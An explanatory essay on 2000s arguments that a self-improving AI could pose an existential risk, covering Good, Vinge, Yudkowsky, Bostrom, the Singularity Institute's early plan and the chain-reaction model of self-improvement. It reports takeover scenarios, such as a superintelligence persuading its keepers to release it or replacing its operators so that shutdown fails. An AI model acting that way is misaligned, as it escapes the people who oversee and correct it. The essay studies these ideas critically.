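# Early arguments that a self-improving AI could pose a risk comparable to nuclear war or asteroid impact

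## What was claimed, and who claimed it?

During the 2000s, a small group of programmers, philosophers and futurists argued that an artificial intelligence able to rewrite its own program might improve faster than people could respond, and that humanity might not survive. They listed this risk alongside nuclear war and a large asteroid impact. Many of them had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first planned to build such an AI itself.

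### The case in five claims

The group's writings contain many side arguments, but the main case comes down to five claims.

1. People can build a general AI (AGI for short), meaning an AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a human can.
2. Such an AI could improve its own design and use the improved design to find further improvements. The name for this process is recursive self-improvement.
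3. The process could carry the AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, in so short a time that people cannot respond. Writers on the subject call so quick a rise a hard takeoff.
4. The AI's goals would not be safe for people by default. Its makers would have to work out beforehand how to give it goals that were.
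5. The danger therefore belongs beside nuclear war and asteroid impact.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) is the Institute's own short statement of the first four claims. On the first, they wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades, but nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either. On speed, they wrote that each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next, but that the easiest improvements come first and leave harder ones behind. They still expected a fast rise, partly because of a possible hardware overhang, in which enough computing power already exists when someone finds the software for general AI to run many copies at high speed from the start. On goals, they worried that an AI with no ill will would find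 other uses for the energy and materials people need to stay alive, and they dismissed the robot rebellion shown in films.

The fifth claim takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity as a whole could recover, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia might. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" as an existential risk and called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the risks of the coming century.

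The conclusion depends on which of these claims a reader accepts. If the rise took several decades, people might notice an AI's bad goals and correct them, much as they have learned to manage other hazardous technologies by trial and error. If safe goals came easily, a hard takeoff might be the best thing that ever happened. None of the first four claims has to be certain, though. When the possible loss is the whole human future, a modest probability is enough to list AI alongside nuclear war and asteroid impact, which is why the word "could" is so important in these texts. This makes the case hard to refute outright, but its strength depends on probabilities that nobody in the 2000s knew how to measure.

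### Where the ideas came from

The idea of machines that build better machines is about as old as the electronic computer. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collected early statements of it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that a simple automaton can only build automata simpler than itself, so every generation loses something. Above a critical level of complexity the loss stops, each automaton can build others "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process may "become explosive". Von Neumann was discussing reproduction and complexity and made no claim about intelligence, but almost every later version of the argument included a similar threshold, below which chains of machines die out and above which they grow. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that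 people should at some stage expect them to take control.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964, published in 1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

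The first step in this reasoning is nearly true by definition, since a machine that far surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at engineering. The rest is less secure. Good gave no reason why each generation of machines should be able to make the next improvement, and he did not estimate how long a generation would last. He also started from a machine already well above human level, and he only guessed at how to reach it from more ordinary AI. If engineers could build a machine of human ability, he thought, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He considered one objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could keep its job and improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

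Good saw promise as well as danger in an ultraintelligent machine. In his opening sentence, he wrote that human survival depended on building one early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. In a 1970 paper, which lukeprog excerpts, Good argued that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its "motivation". He wanted an association to study the matter, and the Singularity Institute was founded thirty years later.

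Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, brought these arguments to the internet generation with a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Once any of these succeeded, he argued, the greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale, leading to "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

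Vinge's evidence was the steady growth of computing power and an analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations faster still would open a comparable gap. An analogy like this can make a fast change imaginable but can't establish how fast it would be, and Vinge himself described a future in which hardware progress levels off and superhuman intelligence never emerges.

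Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but left out its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Confining it would fail, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually persuade them to release it, and strict built-in rules would make it less capable than rival machines without them. Governments could not stop the work by law, because the advantage to whoever went ahead was too large. Vinge named physical extinction as "one possibility" and thought there might be worse ones, but he did not estimate how likely any of them were.

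### The people and the meeting places

Much of the discussion that followed took place on an email list started in 1991 by the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both posted there. In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list (1998) spent two weeks debating the Singularity with Vinge. Vinge sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no Singularity. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would call a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. His second choice was that nothing would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the exchange, complained that many people on the list saw a big fast change coming, but "few seem to agree on what that is or ...".

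In *Re: seed AI*, sent to the list in November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term "seed AI", which he explained as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. As he developed the idea, a seed AI would start out less able than a human and gradually improve itself. Good had instead imagined a vast artificial neural network that would learn somewhat as a child does and would already be far more capable than its makers when the explosion began. The process could begin earlier with a seed AI, provided that a program of less than human ability can understand its own workings well enough to improve them. Another member of the list immediately asked what "understand" meant for a program, and Yudkowsky referred him to a design document.

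By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about an AI's goals as well as its design. His term "Friendly AI", from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, means both an AI with reliably benevolent goals and the study of how to build one. He then presented the argument to academic readers in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that he had found no major works on the global risks of AI to cite, and virtually no discussion in the technical literature.

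Bostrom gave the subject an academic base. He was at Yale when his paper on existential risks appeared, and later moved to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, also took up the subject. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) used von Neumann's work on microeconomics to argue that self-improving systems would converge on a common architecture, whatever their initial design. He thought some of the traits he expected could bring peace and prosperity, but warned that the worst were "characteristic of human psychopaths".

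He presented that paper at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Institute held every year from 2006 to 2012. The second was held at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts in September 2007. The crowd was large for a subject with almost no technical literature. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, estimated it at about 1,000, while Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, put it at about 600.

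### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The people in that hall used the word "singularity" in different senses. In this community it usually meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history expected to follow, but that definition covers several theses. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three of them in a September post on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and for each he distinguished a modest core claim from a bolder one.

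The first thesis, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. In the bold version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a forecaster can use them to predict the date AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its leading advocate.

Vinge's thesis, which Yudkowsky labelled the event horizon, is that human brains have produced every advance so far, and that a future shaped by better ones will be stranger than an extension of the present. The bold version holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could foresee what it would do.

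Good and Yudkowsky both argued for the thesis of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and some of that technology can improve intelligence in turn, creating a feedback loop. In the bold version of the thesis, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so ability rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits. If the average were below one, the improvements would eventually stop.

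Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another, but their bold versions tend to conflict. For example, predicting that progress will follow a smooth curve through the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts the claims that the future is unpredictable and that there will be a sudden surge.

Only the intelligence explosion supports treating self-improving AI as a sudden danger. Accelerating change may supply the cheap computing power, but with smooth growth people would have warning, and there would be no single moment when they lost control. The strong form of the event horizon would undermine the case, because if nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence, nobody can predict that it will be dangerous, and the fourth claim fails. The group therefore needed a middle position, that people can foresee some broad features of a greater mind but not its particular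 moves.

Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians email list, had argued in 1998 that a crude model of a more complex mind can still be useful. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it does well by treating people as large animals to avoid. Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. An observer who looked inside the program couldn't tell whether it would win, but might well see that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. However, Deep Blue's programmers had written its goal in plain code, and it was an open question whether anyone could read a general AI's goals in the same way.

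### Disagreement about the danger

Few of these people saw themselves as predicting doom. Kurzweil, by far the best known, was mainly an optimist. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He discussed dangers but expected people to merge with their machines and benefit enormously. The Institute declined to predict whether things would go well or badly. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI with the right goals might help to eradicate diseases and even avert nuclear war. For that reason, and because they doubted that a restrictive treaty would hold, they preferred research on Friendly AI to a ban. Kurzweil and the Institute both expected superhuman machines, and they disagreed mostly about the fourth claim, which concerned how hard it would be to make such machines safe.

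The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build general AI himself, agreed that advanced AI carried risks and was potentially an existential one. But he rejected a stronger thesis, which he attributed to the Singularity Institute, that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably undergo a hard takeoff and then probably end in disaster. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he reported that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding "a clear logical argument" for this thesis, so he had to construct one himself. His complaint was partly fair, because the pieces of the argument were scattered over mailing lists, web pages and book chapters, and the Institute's own summary ran to only a few pages. Goertzel also objected specifically to the claim that disaster was probable, which leaves the weaker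 claim that it could happen more or less intact.

Sceptics elsewhere in AI tended to reject the argument earlier, at the second claim. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalled that self-improvement had been on the field's agenda since its founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956. The belief that a program could keep learning and improving itself indefinitely had since been dismissed as the "bootstrap fallacy". The record supported the sceptics, since researchers had, Hall wrote, tried to build such a system for half a century and consistently failed.

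## Why did the Singularity Institute first want to build such an AI quickly?

Despite fifty years of failed attempts, Yudkowsky was planning at the end of the 1990s to build a self-improving AI himself. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity first. By nanotechnology he meant machines that assemble materials atom by atom and can copy themselves, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised in the 1980s. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he decided to write in April 1999, he called AI the best candidate for creating greater-than-human intelligence, and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wrote that people had to create an AI to win, and that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology".

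### A deadline, not a forecast

Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for finishing the work and said he would prefer 2005, though he wrote that the target was "not the most likely date". He based the target on estimates of when AI, nanotechnology and the copying of human minds into computers would each arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of minds at 2040. He at first gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI. He thought money and effort could close that gap, because AI was fairly easy to invest in and speed up.

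He called the numbers his best guesses, and the most important one was wrong. Nobody had built self-copying nanotechnological weapons by 2010, or has since. His account of the danger also lacked detail. He expected the invention to lead quickly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse, but admitted he found it hard to picture how. He thought nuclear war alone would set civilisation back ten to fifty years without wiping out humanity. The survivors would then face the same race again, so he suggested storing knowledge of AI where it might survive.

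Yudkowsky also set out a rule for choosing between actions, which was to multiply the value of each possible future by the probability that it follows from the action, then add up the results. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with a probability of 50%. For another action, the probabilities are 20% and 45%. If a Singularity counts as +1, the war as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic and relied on rough rules drawn from it.

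This calculation is questionable because it counts every Singularity as +1. If half of them went badly enough to count as −1, the average would be zero and there would be no reason to hurry. Yudkowsky thought people were in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He doubted that it mattered whether a mature superhuman mind had started out as a human or as an AI.

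His plan began with a new programming language and a basic AI toolkit, both open-source. Businesses would use the toolkit to write and debug their software, and an industry would grow up around it and pay for better versions. Since the toolkit worked on program code, improving it would also be a step towards a seed AI, which the Singularity Institute would eventually run on rented supercomputers. He guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to run for three years. He expected public opposition and wanted the project to be ready to fight or evade regulation, if necessary by moving to Australia or China.

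After the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of the plan had become obsolete. The Institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open source, and it might not need to start an industry. A private team would design a seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky's stated reason was that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought; he had not yet changed his mind about the danger. He kept the old plan in case the problem proved harder.

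### Joy's proposal to stop

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shared the fear of nanotechnology but came to the opposite conclusion. His Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped intelligent robots with nanotechnology and genetic engineering. All three could copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread, and individuals might misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030. After a career trying to make software reliable, he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. He judged that defences against each technology would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit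 of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, and an international ban followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that his three technologies would be harder to control. Companies were developing them for ordinary commercial purposes, so inspections would have to be on an unprecedented scale and would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

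Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky gave a longer reply the following year in *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected to Joy's repeated statement that "we" must give up these technologies, because humanity was not united enough to act as a "we". He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement. A ban would therefore leave people who cared less about safety in the lead. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing.

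He also thought that fear led people to choose badly between risks. In his example, one policy gives a 5% chance of escaping the danger entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction. Another guarantees a 20% risk of extinction. The first policy carries an 85.5% chance of extinction overall, but it may feel safer because it offers some hope of escape. The numbers are invented, and the example supports his case only if a failed ban would make things that much worse.

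Yudkowsky recommended choosing a technology one likes and speeding it up instead of seeking a ban, because a small group can start without a political majority. This is a good argument against a complete and permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay, which might give researchers time to make AI safer. Yudkowsky thought delay would backfire. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding, but it does not obviously make an AI's goals safer. He argued that someone might eventually create an AI by accident. The argument is incomplete because researchers could use the extra years to study goals, and their understanding might improve faster than the hardware.

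### From good by default to good by design

Yudkowsky's own position also began to shift in *Creating Friendly AI*. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message announcing the first draft, he recalled that in September 2000 he had paused work on his main paper on AI design to write a small companion piece about friendliness. Eight months later, the companion piece was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

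He had come to see an AI's goals as something its makers had to design. The Institute had started out in a hurry because it assumed that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality", a phrase from MIRI's own 2024 account of its history, quoted in a reply to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025). Greater intelligence would make an AI better at reaching whatever goals it had, without giving it a reason to adopt better ones. The assumption is tempting because people do sometimes become kinder as they learn and reflect, but those people already have sympathy and a sense of fairness, and an AI might have neither.

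By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted only part of this. He now wrote that failure could deprive humanity of its future, and he pointed out that badly programmed superintelligence was fourth of the eleven sudden extinction risks on Bostrom's list. But he still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help with every later danger. He expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming time as the rest of the AI. He also thought that if the programmers built in a mistaken belief, the AI would discover and correct it as it matured.

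His safeguards also combined caution with haste. He proposed that the AI count the improvements it made while nobody was watching. At 50,000 it would slow down and call its programmers, and if it somehow reached 51,000 it would stop until they arrived. But he wanted any such controlled rise to be fast, so that a project that ignored friendliness would not gain a significant lead.

Yudkowsky gave up the goal of building such an AI quickly in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He worked out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, as far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to create a superhuman mind, that mind would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even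 after he began working on Friendly AI, he wrote, the possibility of failure had not felt real to him.

This also changed how he thought about rivals. He and others had argued that a project that stopped to work on safety would lose to projects that did not. He now saw that being the most careful project was no protection if its design was still fatal. He concluded that he should admit he did not know how to build a safe AI and wait until he did. In the comments on the essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, called this strategy risky. Legg expected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited to finish the safety work would probably not be the first to build one. He also thought that people who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

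In the 2006 draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky still held that a small group could speed up a technology it favoured, but that slowing one down took a majority and stopping one took nearly everyone. In the Institute's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They worried about an AI arms race, which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. Friendly AI was still their main approach, but they also suggested research on international cooperation and on other routes, including computer emulations of human brains.

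### Was the Institute itself racing?

It is less clear when the Institute stopped planning to build the AI itself. In a 2011 video quoted in a reply to Dai, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013 the renamed institute changed its mission statement so that it would build such an AI only "as necessary".

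Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, maintains that it was a bad plan even given what people knew at the time. He argues that a small team that needed speed and secrecy could not get enough outside scrutiny of its work. Even in cryptography, which is simpler and much better understood than AI, experts have published security proofs that anyone could check, and others found years later that the proofs rested on a false assumption. Dai also asks who would have had the right to launch an AI that changed the whole world. He thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short of working, because otherwise the Institute might well have destroyed the world.

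Others in the discussion partly defended the plan. One said it was reasonable to try to solve the problem, as long as nobody built the AI without a real and thoroughly checked solution. Dai replied that he could not recall the Institute saying, while it pursued its plans, that nobody should build general AI. Another commenter doubted that the plan had sped up anyone else much, since DeepMind's founders probably never saw the Institute as a serious rival. The Institute may have had more influence through its talks and introductions. According to an article Dai cites, Legg first heard of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The same publicity also helped create the field of AI safety, so this commenter was unsure whether it had done more good than harm.

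By 2013 the Institute still hoped its own kind of AI would come first, but it was not taking what it saw as the quickest route. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, one participant said that the fastest way to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that put safety first would choose a very different design that offered guarantees about the system's behaviour. In 2023 the Institute began pursuing, as one of its main goals, an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That is close to the relinquishment Yudkowsky had called "implausible to the point of impossibility" in 2001.

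### Correcting an error, or lacking evidence?

Yudkowsky deserves credit for changing his mind in 2002. He described his error in public and gave up the plan he had helped to found an institute to carry out. He wrote that anyone in the field who admitted to not being ready to write code immediately lost standing. Dai, a persistent critic, thinks Yudkowsky's ability to change his mind probably puts him in at least the top 1% of people. But Yudkowsky said he had gone six years without properly revising his views, and Dai thinks his later positions were often seriously wrong too. One reader of the 2008 essay asked how much such large mistakes had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current beliefs.

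A less flattering explanation for his complete reversal is that there was so little evidence for either view. Nobody built a seed AI between 1999 and 2002, and he did not cite any experiment as his reason for changing course. He used the same general facts about computers and brains to argue first for building the AI quickly and then for waiting.

However, the warning was easier to defend than the original plan. The plan depended on the very strong claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind would turn out good whatever its makers did, and a person can drop that claim on noticing that there is no good argument for it. The warning needed only the weaker claim that good goals are not guaranteed. But this kind of reasoning cannot show how often an AI would end up with bad goals, so it gives much less support to the view that disaster was probable.

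The lack of evidence matters more for the beliefs that Yudkowsky kept. Both before and after 2002, he thought that a seed AI could improve itself far beyond human ability, perhaps very quickly, though nobody had tested this in either period. The belief gave him a reason to hurry while he expected the result to be good, and a reason for alarm once he doubted that it would be.

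## Why would a program that rewrites itself keep getting better?

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for this belief in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long paper on how minds work. When he wrote it, he still hoped to build a seed AI as soon as the Institute had the money. The paper appeared in 2007 in a book co-edited by Goertzel, who later became a critic of the Institute.

Most of the paper concerns general intelligence, because Yudkowsky thought an AI needed some of it before it could usefully work on itself. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single key to intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing. He thought intelligence came from many specialised, interdependent parts, so no simple program could start from nothing and turn itself into a mind. He therefore agreed with much of what sceptics meant by the "bootstrap fallacy", and wrote that self-improvement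 was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A seed AI would start as a crude but complete mind. Its programmers would do nearly all the early work, and the AI would take on a larger share as it became more capable.

### From compiler to programmer

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the result faster, for example by dropping calculations that don't affect the output. A programmer can run such a compiler on its own source code and get a faster copy, but the copy applies the same rules, so repeating the process gains nothing. Yudkowsky put optimizing compilers at the bottom of his scale. They apply a fixed set of routines, stop when the routines have nothing left to change, and leave the program's design as it was.

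A program that searches through possible changes to itself can sometimes find more improvements when given more computing power, but each one takes much more searching than the last. If each improvement takes ten times as much searching as the one before, a thousand times more computing power yields only three more. Yudkowsky also thought such a search could find only a limited range of improvements, however long it ran.

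To go further, Yudkowsky argued, an AI would have to understand what its code is for. His example was a stack, a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item first. Programmers can build a stack in two different ways, and anyone who knows what a stack does can replace one version with the other. He thought no AI of 2002 could work out for itself that the two versions were equivalent. An AI with a deeper understanding could connect a piece of code to its effect on thinking, such as how quickly the code brings up a useful concept. It could then invent and test new methods, though he added that they need not be good.

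Yudkowsky expected an AI to have a large advantage at programming. People see without effort because much of the brain turns light into objects before conscious thought begins, but they have no such sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, who has to place every dot by reasoning. An AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming before it equalled them at anything else. It would also never get bored. Compilers already outdid people at low-level optimization for that reason, though an expert could still beat them on a short stretch of code. The paper contained no design for such a sense, and language models later learned to program without one.

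Yudkowsky used several separate scales to describe the path from compiler to programmer, and an AI could be further along one than another. The table shows three of them.

| Stage | What the AI can do with its code | How far its improvements lead | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make code faster without changing the method | Fixed routines run out | The programmers; the AI is no more use than a compiler |
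| 2 | Replace one method with another that serves the same purpose | More computing power buys a few more improvements, at a steeply rising cost | The programmers; the AI improves a handful of parts |
| 3 | Invent methods and test them against simple measures of usefulness | Many small improvements are always available, but only the programmers open up new kinds | The programmers supply nearly all the ideas; the AI may do much of the labour |
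| 4 | Invent a new way of thinking and fit it into the whole system | Some of the AI's own improvements open up new kinds | Both make the same sort of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

He wrote that he stopped the list there because AI researchers treated anything beyond it as taboo. He then described the missing stages, in which the AI would equal its programmers, then overtake them, until eventually progress could continue without them.

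For the later stages, he argued that people would already have solved the problem once. If programmers can build an AI of roughly human ability, he saw no reason why that AI could never learn to do what they had done. This is persuasive about what is possible in principle, but it is a weaker guide to how much the AI would add, because an AI equal to one person is not equal to the team that built it. One more programmer makes little difference to a group of a hundred, so the AI would have to be unusually good at programming, or run in many copies, before its share of the work mattered much.

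### Weak and strong self-improvement

Human knowledge has grown faster and faster for thousands of years while the human brain has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement, in which something of roughly constant ability, here the brain, adds to a store of knowledge, and the larger store makes further additions easier. He described human evolution in the same terms, because genes for intelligence and language created openings for more genes of the same kind, even though the process of natural selection did not itself improve.

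In strong self-improvement, the changes an AI makes to itself also improve its ability to make further changes. An AI might become better at programming, use that skill to rewrite the part of itself that learns, and then learn to program even better. Yudkowsky expected this feedback to have little effect at first. If an AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself and its programmers then make it more intelligent, it may be able to improve those parts again, but the effect could easily end there. The feedback grows only as the AI rewrites more of the system itself.

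He also warned against using human history to predict the pace. Knowledge grew exponentially because an already powerful intelligence was producing it. A seed AI would start out weak, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

The line between the two kinds is less sharp than the terms suggest, because writing, mathematics, schools and computers have changed how well people think as well as how much they know. Yudkowsky accepted this in his 2006 draft, writing that discoveries do, to a limited extent, improve the ability to make discoveries, but that nobody had yet rewritten the brain. Partial feedback has sustained growth for a very long time, but history contains no case of the full loop, which Yudkowsky said had no analogue in any known process. The idea was therefore hard to dismiss by pointing to past trends, but he also had no data on how the full loop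 would behave.

### The test

An AI can keep improving itself only if the improvements it finds at its present level make it intelligent enough to find a new set once those are used up, and the new set is large enough to carry it to the next level. Yudkowsky called this problem the ladder question. He also compared the process to a row of dominoes, where how hard the first one falls matters less than whether each stands close enough to knock over the next.

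A little arithmetic makes the test precise. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. One improvement then triggers *k* more, those trigger *k*² more, and so on, and the total including the first is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), provided that *k* is less than 1.

If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, so the feedback doubles the value of the original improvement. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. The difference takes time to show. After fifty rounds, a chain with *k* at 0.9 has produced just under 10 improvements and has almost stopped, while one with *k* at 1.1 has produced about 1,280 and is still growing.

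Yudkowsky did not know the value of *k* for any real or imagined AI. In the 2002 paper he admitted that nobody knew how capable an AI would have to be before its progress could sustain itself, or how fast it would improve after that. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he still treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in itself as an open question. A more recent form of the test, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality.

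A single measurement of *k* would not settle the matter, because *k* can change as the program improves. The easiest improvements usually come first, so *k* may fall. If the first improvement leads to 1.5 more, but *k* then falls by a tenth in every round, the chain grows for four rounds, then shrinks, and ends with a total of about 20 improvements. Using more general mathematics, Ord (2026) similarly shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because poor returns at one level may give way to better ones at another.

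A program could improve itself a great deal even if its improvements eventually stop. According to *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, returns diminish at each level of a system, from its hardware to its main algorithm, but gains at different levels may multiply. The paper counts around thirty sublevels. If each gave only a 20% gain and the gains did multiply, the system would become about 240 times better without runaway self-improvement. A runaway process, meanwhile, may soon hit a ceiling.

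### Would progress stop near the human level?

Yudkowsky thought intelligence might have a ceiling but saw no reason to expect it at the human level. He argued that humans are only the first species intelligent enough to ask the question, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for every possible mind fell there.

He also thought natural selection had left much room for improvement, because it cannot make two changes that help together but do harm separately. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The spare words could specify new amino acids, but changing the meaning of one would garble proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely plan coordinated changes, and an AI that could do the same to its own design might find improvements that evolution could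 never have reached.

This is a good argument against treating human intelligence as a natural maximum. It is a weaker reason to think an AI would pass quickly through the human range, as Yudkowsky expected. An AI that people build, test and teach might well slow down near their own level, because beyond it they could no longer help it improve. Ord includes a shortage of suitable training data among the limits that could stop an AI well short of the best possible intelligence. Such a stall would not be a coincidence, because it would result from how people made the AI.

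### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky later gave a physical example of such a threshold. His chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. In 1933, when it took weeks of work to split a handful of atomic nuclei, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from them as "moonshine". In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started up the reactor, which they had built by stacking layers of uranium and graphite under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago.

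When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Physicists use *k* for the average number that do so per split. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. When the team withdrew the last control rod far enough, *k* rose to 1.0006 and the reaction began to double every two minutes. They let it run for 28 minutes, so it doubled 14 times and grew by a factor of about 16,000.

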